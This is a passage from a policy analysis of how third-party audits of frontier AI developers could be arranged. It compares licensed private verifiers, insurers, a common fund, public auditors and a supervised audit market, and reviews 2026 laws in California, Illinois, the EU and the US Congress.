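The non-profit Fathom promotes a version of regulatory markets in which the licensed bodies are called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy oversight. Developers that pass would get a mark of trust and a clearer legal position. This may attract careful developers, but those that expect to fail can stay out.

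Scholl objects that IVOs would do the minimum the government accepted and compete on speed and price. He points out that the government also certified the credit rating agencies, but banks could still shop for ratings. He doesn't expect customers to insist on strict verification either. Someone buying a new building wants it to meet the fire code, but a company buying an AI system may prefer more features to more safety, because much of the harm could fall on others.

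*What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, defends IVOs but does not address Scholl directly. Its main safeguard is that the government could revoke the licence of an IVO that misled the government, lost its independence or used outdated methods. Hadfield and Clark add that private regulators would have reason to expose a rival that was cheating to win customers. They also think a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. They blame the rating agencies' failure on weak supervision, since the agencies were protected from liability and the government did not formally oversee their ratings.

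Evidence from similar markets mostly supports Scholl. Chile's vehicle inspection stations could lose their licences and had weekly official visits, but they still became more lenient when a competitor arrived. Rating agencies seem to have matched lenient rivals rather than exposed them. However, Chilean officials mainly checked equipment and premises. An agency that retested some of the AI models an IVO had passed would deter leniency more strongly.

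The government would also need to be willing to carry out that threat, which would be hard if only two IVOs could test for a particular danger. Hadfield and Clark would limit each regulator's market share and make switching easy, so that no regulator became indispensable. Easy switching would let developers leave an inefficient regulator, as Hadfield and Clark intend, but it would also help them leave a strict regulator for a lenient one, and a law cannot easily distinguish the two cases.

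### Insurers

*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, criticises proposals that let developers select and pay independent verification organisations (IVOs). It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses its own money if it underestimates the danger. The insurer could test a model itself or hire an evaluator.

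Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and an audit costs $500,000. If the audit leads the developer to fix a fault, and the fix lowers the chance of a full claim by 0.1 percentage points, the insurer saves $1 million in claims on average. If the auditor wrongly passed the developer, the insurer would still be exposed to the risk it had paid to discover. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to cover at least some of the losses from its own mistakes.

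Proposals usually cite boiler insurance as a precedent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. TÜV Rheinland's later work on PIP's breast implants differed because the manufacturer paid it for certification and it did not insure the women who received the implants.

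Frontier AI is harder to insure than boilers. One boiler explosion seldom causes another, so an insurer with many customers can predict its total losses fairly well. A flaw in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also have little data on past losses to use in setting premiums. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents to provide that data.

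The largest disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay, which also weakens insurers' incentive to prevent them. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and the insurance covers $1 billion. A test that lowered the disaster's probability by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $10 million to society but only $100,000 to the insurer. If the test cost $500,000, the insurer would not pay for it, even though the benefit to society would be 20 times the cost.

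CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. This could keep insurance available, but it would not give insurers more reason to look for dangers whose costs the backstop would cover. The Act also requires every nuclear plant operator to pay part of the cost of a major accident at any plant. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

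Compulsory insurance also works only as well as the liability law behind it. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risks until governments clarify who is liable for harm. If victims seldom win in court, insurers seldom pay and have little reason to care about the risk. Even when claims are likely to succeed, an insurer can raise the premium instead of ordering a test, and if it does order one, it has no obvious reason to publish the results.

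Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be more useful for ordinary losses from deploying AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have begun excluding AI from their general policies, which often requires government approval. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these exclusions quickly, so companies know whether they need separate cover. They also want governments to require the frontier developers they buy from to have explicit AI cover.

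### A common fund

Developers could also pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow as developers invested more. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each leading company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

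At 2026 prices, an audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a single contribution of $10 million would pay for between 16 and 33 audits. METR's difficulty in hiring suggests that qualified people would probably run out before the money did.

A fund could also reward good work, which random assignment does not, by giving more assignments to evaluators that found more planted flaws or whose results held up in back-checks. Evaluators would then compete for the approval of a buyer with no product to release. This works only if the people running the fund want accurate reports.

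The companies that finance the fund might try to influence it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should set up the fund and provide its first money. If five companies made equal, voluntary contributions, one unhappy company could threaten to withdraw 20% of the budget. Developers could also influence the fund less openly, by pressing for eligibility rules that excluded a critical evaluator or for a list of approved methods that left out the hardest tests.

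Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Meridian Institute initially ran the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund in this way. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period, giving them a protected way to report interference, and penalising companies that retaliate. These protections are sensible, but a voluntary fund would struggle to penalise a company that could leave.

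A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would solve that problem. But Congress and the SEC can still put pressure on the PCAOB, so a levy replaces some of the industry's influence with the government's. Neither kind of fund would by itself give evaluators access to the models. In Gujarat, the law required factories to be audited regardless of who paid the auditor.

### Which audits governments should do themselves

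Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Different organisations can do each part. Stein and colleagues use three steps to decide who should do what:

1. Assess how critical the work is. It is more critical if the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the auditor needs sensitive information, or the company's claims are expensive to verify. The more critical it is, the stronger the case for a public body or for private auditors that a public body appoints.
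2. For less critical work, consider efficiency. The best choice is whoever has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most easily.
3. Assign each part of each kind of audit to a suitable organisation.

A public body might therefore design a test of an AI model's biological weapons risk and judge the results, but let private specialists help run it. For a routine check of a developer's management procedures, private auditors could collect the evidence and the public body could review their work.

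The steps come from nine cases: the approval of aircraft, radio devices and medical software; cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors; the audit of company accounts; the monitoring of financial products; and the oversight of large online platforms. Public bodies generally did more where the work was more critical and a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, public bodies had a large role in all three parts of an audit. For the security of radio devices, they only assessed the auditors, while private auditors collected and judged the evidence.

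This pattern supports the recommendations less than it may seem to, because Stein and colleagues assume, rather than test, that oversight works well when it suits an industry's conditions. In aviation, for example, the FAA had a large official role but did not understand a critical part of the 737 MAX. Knowing who is responsible for an inspection may therefore not show who understands the product.

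There is a theoretical case for public audits that does not depend on those nine industries. In Bova and colleagues' model, a government regulator that detects unsafe behaviour as well as private regulators do deters more of it, because it always tests thoroughly. Private regulators still do better overall in the model, because they stop investing in good tests where they cannot change companies' behaviour, whereas the government slows companies down even when the risk is too small to justify it. That advantage matters less as the possible harm to outsiders grows, so occasional unnecessary delay may be worth accepting to guard against the worst dangers of frontier AI.

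Staffing is the practical obstacle. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can recruit enough technical experts, and they think public employees have little incentive to develop new testing methods. The UK AI Security Institute has technical staff, and its American counterpart found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which is evidence against the strongest version of that view. But a few hundred public experts could not examine every change to every model. Stein and colleagues suggest having them do the most critical work, appointing private auditors from a pool for the rest, and funding it with public money and industry fees. They also want the law to guarantee access, because a public evaluator that needs a developer's invitation has some of the same reasons as a private one to avoid offending the developer.

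### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose keeping a private market for audits but creating a non-profit oversight body, modelled on the PCAOB, to inspect the auditors. The government would approve the body's standards. It could accredit auditors, fine them or remove their accreditation, and could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the civil service, which would help it recruit people who understand the work they are checking.

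The oversight body would need protection from the AI companies and the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding and a board with substantial representation from outside both industries. To prevent one government from controlling it, they would let several governments appoint and remove board members. That might protect the body from the kind of pressure the PCAOB faced in 2025, but governments that disagreed about AI could block one another's appointments.

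Accreditation would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics. Auditors could then qualify in specialities such as biosecurity or computer security. People without accreditation could still help with technical work. To increase the number of auditors, Brundage and colleagues would offer university researchers extra training through the accreditation programme. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, recommends that bodies overseeing AI auditors also keep public registers, publish the results of disciplinary cases and regularly reassess auditors' competence.

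Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors some protection from lawsuits, because a small organisation might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. Because this protection also leaves careless auditors with less to lose, they would limit it to auditors who followed best practice, and they warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

Creating the oversight body may take years because it requires new laws. Until then, Brundage and colleagues suggest that independent watchdogs report on the quality of AI audits at least every three months. These reports would include how often different auditors reach the same conclusion. AI companies are among the possible funders they name for this work, which could give the watchdogs the same conflict of interest as the auditors they assess.

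A weakness of supervision is that developers could still choose and pay their auditors. The PCAOB's record suggests that inspections can improve audits even under this arrangement. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to make auditor shopping harder. They also call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, including through insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy. They consider payment by insurers or regulators particularly promising, but recommend no payment model because there is so little evidence.

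Some organisations with a stake in that choice help fund the research. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the funders of Brundage's non-profit, AVERI, include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business. People from both organisations also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. These ties do not make the paper's arguments wrong, and it does not recommend the insurers' model, which is some evidence of independence.

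Better evidence would require trials. The 33 experts at a 2024 workshop on regulatory markets also called for pilot projects, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. An ordinary pilot could test whether a scheme was practical, but comparing payment models would take many more evaluations. If a new payment model cut false passes from 29% to 5%, as the Gujarat reforms did, a trial would need about 40 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR's own list of risk assessments and reviews has only 22 entries. Researchers would also have to know which passes were false. A faster trial could give evaluators several AI models with planted flaws and vary who hired and paid the evaluators.

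### How the proposals answer the six questions

Most of the proposals leave something open, particularly how much of the result the public would see.

| Question | Licensed private regulators | Insurers | Common fund | Public body | Supervised private market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer, from those with a licence | The insurer, though the developer may choose the insurer | The fund | The government, which does the audit or appoints someone | Probably the developer, under standard contract terms |
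| Who pays? | The developer | The insurer, using the developer's premiums | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | Taxpayers and the industry | Not settled |
| Who writes the standard? | The government sets outcomes and private regulators choose methods | The insurer, guided by liability law | The fund approves methods, using outside advice | The public body, with help from private auditors | The oversight body, with government approval |
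| Who checks the auditor? | The licensing agency | The insurer, which can compare reports with later claims | The fund, and later accreditation bodies | The public body checks private auditors, but who checks the public body is less clear | The oversight body |
| Who sees the result? | The licensing agency sees enough to judge the regulator; publication is not settled | The insurer and the developer, unless a law requires publication | Not settled | The public body; publication depends on the law | The developer's board sees everything, some regulators may too, and the public gets a summary |
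| Who bears the cost of a false pass? | Mostly the public; the regulator may lose its licence | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the public or a government backstop | Mostly the public; the assessor may lose future work | Mostly the public | Mostly the public; the auditor may face a fine or lose its accreditation |

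## Laws and pledges that create a market for AI audits

Legislators adopted some of these ideas in 2026, but they let developers choose their own auditors. California and Connecticut gave AI auditors official status without requiring anyone to hire one. Illinois required yearly audits of the largest developers, and the European Union had already included outside evaluation in a code that most leading developers signed.

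| Law or pledge | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who can check the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | The developer | The Government Operations Agency, or the Board of Accountancy if the auditor is an accountant |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | The developer | The consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five organisations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | State officials can read the audit reports |
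| EU Code of Practice | Yes for developers that signed it, with two exceptions | The developer | The EU's AI Office can question the developer's choice |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | It would be, for the largest developers | The developer | Federal overseers, who would license auditors |
| White House Accord | No, though the signatories promised to have an external auditor | The developer | Nobody with legal power under the accord |

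### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. It probably doesn't include testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so the law may not cover much of METR's and SecureBio's work.

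Registering is mostly paperwork. The legal text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to provide its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and the procedures and standards it uses. The law also requires each audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills, but no official tests these before the auditor starts work. The agency must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement. However, auditors must also print their registration number on their advertising, and customers may well mistake the number for an endorsement.

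The independence rules are more specific:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit a system or control that it designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is going on.
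- Nobody may work on the audit who, in the previous 12 months, was employed by the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The 12-month cooling-off period applies only to people who move from the client to the auditor. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing its audit. Legislators removed that rule, so an auditor who hopes to work for a client such as OpenAI can apply the day after signing its audit report.

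Licensed accountants do not have to follow these independence rules if they comply with their profession's own, which makes it easy for accounting firms to enter the market. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy.

The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either to publish it. The report must list anything within the scope of the audit that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in its access. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration if it has had a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. But the agency investigates when someone complains, and a client that wrongly passed an audit has no reason to complain. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from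 retaliation. Relying on complaints also weakened enforcement of New York City's hiring law.

Running a register costs money even without quality checks. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 25 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would pay $200,000 to $400,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small non-profit might do other work instead.

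### What an audit does for a developer in court

SB 813 adds a voluntary second tier. The agency can designate auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the methods to do it. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess if the fee does not depend on the result. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to disclose its verdicts. The agency can suspend or end a designation for misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity, among other reasons.

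SB 813 changed a great deal before it passed, especially on liability. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) treat a lawsuit over harm from an AI model in three ways:

1. The first version made certification an affirmative defence. A developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a designated private body had certified the model at the time.
2. The next version created a rebuttable presumption. The court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.
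3. Under the enacted version, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

SB 813 passed without its proposed liability shield. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that legislators were still amending the bill on 26 August, four days before its final votes, so some commentary does not match the final version. AI Frontiers, for example, describes the bill as a liability shield that failed.

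The enacted clause is short, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, calls its exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause covers any audit that follows "a standard identified under this chapter", so the auditor apparently does not have to be an IVO. It also refers to an audit that was performed, whether or not the developer passed. A report listing faults that the developer never fixed could therefore help the injured person rather than the developer.

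That uncertainty affects which auditor a developer will want. In an invented example, a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $200 million. Its model has a 60% chance of passing a strict auditor's review and a 95% chance of passing a lenient one's. If a certificate is a complete defence, a pass from either auditor saves the whole $200 million. If the audit is only evidence, a court might reduce the damages by 20% for a pass from the strict auditor, but by only 5% for a pass from the lenient one, whose methods the other side's lawyers can attack.

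| Effect of a pass in court | Expected saving with the strict auditor | Expected saving with the lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | $120m | $190m |
| Evidence that the court can weigh | $24m | $9.5m |

Under the first draft, this developer would have paid up to $70 million more for the lenient auditor than for the strict one. Under the enacted text, it does better with the strict auditor, but either audit is worth much less to it, so fewer developers may buy one. The developer's preference for the strict auditor depends on whether courts can tell good audits from bad ones. If a pass from the lenient auditor also reduced the damages by 20%, that pass would be worth $38 million and the developer would again prefer the lenient auditor.

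Connecticut chose a middle course in the pilot it enacted in spring 2026. AI Frontiers reports that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. The more a certificate helps, the more the department's own checks on auditors matter, because courts will have less opportunity to correct a lenient audit. The limit of five at least keeps the number of auditors small enough for officials to examine their work closely.

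### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 with the public support of OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill requires developers of large frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the terms give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also list its staff and their conflicts of interest, and explain its methods. The lead auditor signs the report, so a false pass would be traceable to a named person.

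The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the full reports, while the public gets a high-level summary from the developer. Unlike California's law, this gives Illinois officials a regular supply of audit reports to compare, so they could notice if one auditor never found a deviation. But the committee does not describe any licence that a careless auditor could lose, and auditors check developers against frameworks that the developers wrote themselves and can keep vague.

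In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework that proposes legally requiring developers to engage a qualified outside evaluator regularly. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and publish its own review, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the report's main claims. The developer could generally not restrict what the evaluator published, apart from confidential information, so the public would learn much more than it would from a developer's summary.

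### Europe's exception when no evaluator can be found

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and a developer that does not sign it has to show the European Commission that it complies by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

Developers that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer can skip external testing for a risk in two cases: if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe in that respect, or if the developer searched early for evaluators, for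 example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is realistic, since a strict rule could delay a release for months if three small non-profits had no capacity. But it also means that a shortage of evaluators leads to less outside testing rather than a later release. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could advertise unattractive terms and report that nobody suitable had applied. The Code limits this by requiring the developer to justify the exception to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office would need to see the call for evaluators and the applications to know whether the search was genuine.

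The Code defines independence more strictly than California's SB 813 does. Under the Code, an evaluator may not depend on the developer for its finances, operations or management. SB 813 has a similar rule on operations and management, but it requires only that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgement. Even under the Code, an evaluator with many clients could probably take a fee from a developer without depending on it.

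Developers must give the AI Office any available reports from their external evaluators, while the public may see only summaries. If an evaluator wrongly passes a model, the developer remains responsible, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evaluator faces no penalty under the Code, but the risk of a fine gives the developer some reason to want an accurate evaluation.

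### The federal bill and the White House Accord

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to AI Frontiers, it would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was more detailed and called for audits twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the auditors, set rules on their conflicts of interest and received their findings. The center could have referred problems to the Attorney General and suspended or revoked an auditor's licence. It would have published only aggregate findings, so readers could have learned how many developers had failed but not which ones.

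The bill has supporters in both parties, but in September Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, was still calling for a committee vote on it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a similar promise, without a law requiring it, in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. They agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported. A company that broke the promise, or an auditor that gave it a false pass, would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Nearly 30 countries have also backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. The statement may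 persuade some governments to legislate, but it does not bind developers.

### Compulsory audits with few auditors

These rules could create more work than existing evaluators can do. Suppose eight developers are large enough to be covered by the Illinois law, and each releases two substantially new models a year. That law would require eight audits a year. A federal law with audits twice a year would require another 16, unless the same audit could serve for both. In Europe, testing the 16 models for four risks each would take 64 evaluations if no exceptions applied, nearly three times as many as METR has on its whole list.

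A shortage of auditors could make them more honest, at least for a while. If five auditors share eight equally valuable developers, each has 1.6 clients on average. If an auditor that honestly fails a client loses that client half the time, DeAngelo's reasoning implies that honesty is more profitable only when the chance of a dishonest report being exposed is above about 31%. But a developer that must have an audit by the end of the year cannot easily dismiss its auditor if the other four are fully booked. If that reduced the chance of losing the client to 10%, the threshold would fall to about 6%.

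The effect lasts only as long as new auditors are hard to find, and high demand will attract them. If the law does not check auditors' quality, a new firm can offer a quick document review to developers unhappy with established auditors. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI. California will register anyone who submits the required information. Mandatory audits under such laws could produce many auditors but few additional people who can test a model for biological risk.

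Accounting firms will probably take much of the new work, because AB 1405 and SB 315 both concentrate on internal controls and legal compliance, which these firms know well. An accounting firm could establish whether a developer ran the tests it had promised and told its board about the results. But a firm without technical specialists would have trouble judging whether those tests could have detected a dangerous ability.

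Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, is more worried about voluntary tests that a company runs for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Each may be right about different companies. A careful developer might learn less from an auditor it has to hire than from one it invited, but a minimal audit is still an improvement for a developer that would otherwise have had none, unless the public mistakes it for a thorough one.

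### Objections from industry and from a sponsor

An earlier California bill, SB 53, originally required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At least four other bills since 2025 contained audit requirements at some stage, and as of July 2026 none had become law with the requirement intact.

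The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, told a California Senate committee in *Assembly Bill 1405* (2025) that AI auditing was not ready because it lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. This was largely true, but it is a better argument against requiring audits than against AB 1405, which was meant to set some of those rules. The association preferred impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of its own system. These can be useful, but outsiders have to take the company's word for the results.

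Its other main objection was that state-specific standards would undermine international standards from bodies such as ISO. TechNet, another trade group, made a similar complaint about SB 813 in 2026. It pointed to Connecticut's pilot and a proposal in Ohio, and warned that developers could face conflicting sets of "best practices". This is a real problem when qualified people are scarce, because an evaluator who repeats the same check for three states has less time to look for new dangers.

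SB 813 partly answers this objection. The agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere if they also satisfy California's. This saves work, but if states accept each other's audits too readily, a developer could pass an audit in the most lenient state and use the result everywhere. A single national standard would prevent that, but its mistakes would apply to the whole country.

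The California Chamber of Commerce objected to a different part of SB 813, a seven-member commission that would have written standards for every use of AI. It argued that no seven people could have the necessary expertise. The enacted law gives the work to the existing agency, which must consult working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore help shape the criteria for the auditors they later hire.

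Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, bars an auditor from owning part of its client or checking its own work, but a client that dislikes an honest report can still hire a different auditor the next year. Bauer-Kahan has criticised this arrangement herself. She told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", and she asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

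### What California's expert group recommended

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It moved the deadline for publishing IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and set 1 December 2027 for key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked for expert advice on whether state law should require frontier developers to have IVOs on site and to get outside verification of the safety documents they file.

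The experts' report came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout the training, development and deployment of AI models. That summary does not mention evaluators stationed inside developers, so it does not show that the group endorsed compulsory embedding. But verification during training would be hard to do from outside, so legislators could still arrive at compulsory embedding by requiring it.

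The group also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical expertise. Licensing would add the quality check that AB 1405 lacks. Gillian Hadfield was one of the group's four members, but the group went beyond her proposal for regulatory markets. It recommended that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Of the measures in these laws and proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform.

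Developers might still pay for the audits, since the group also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would make audits slightly more expensive and give the state a financial interest in how much developers spend on them. It would have little effect on auditors' honesty if officials assigned the auditor and set the fee.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. Becerra has promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Those measures would give the state more power over dangerous models but would not change who picks the auditors.
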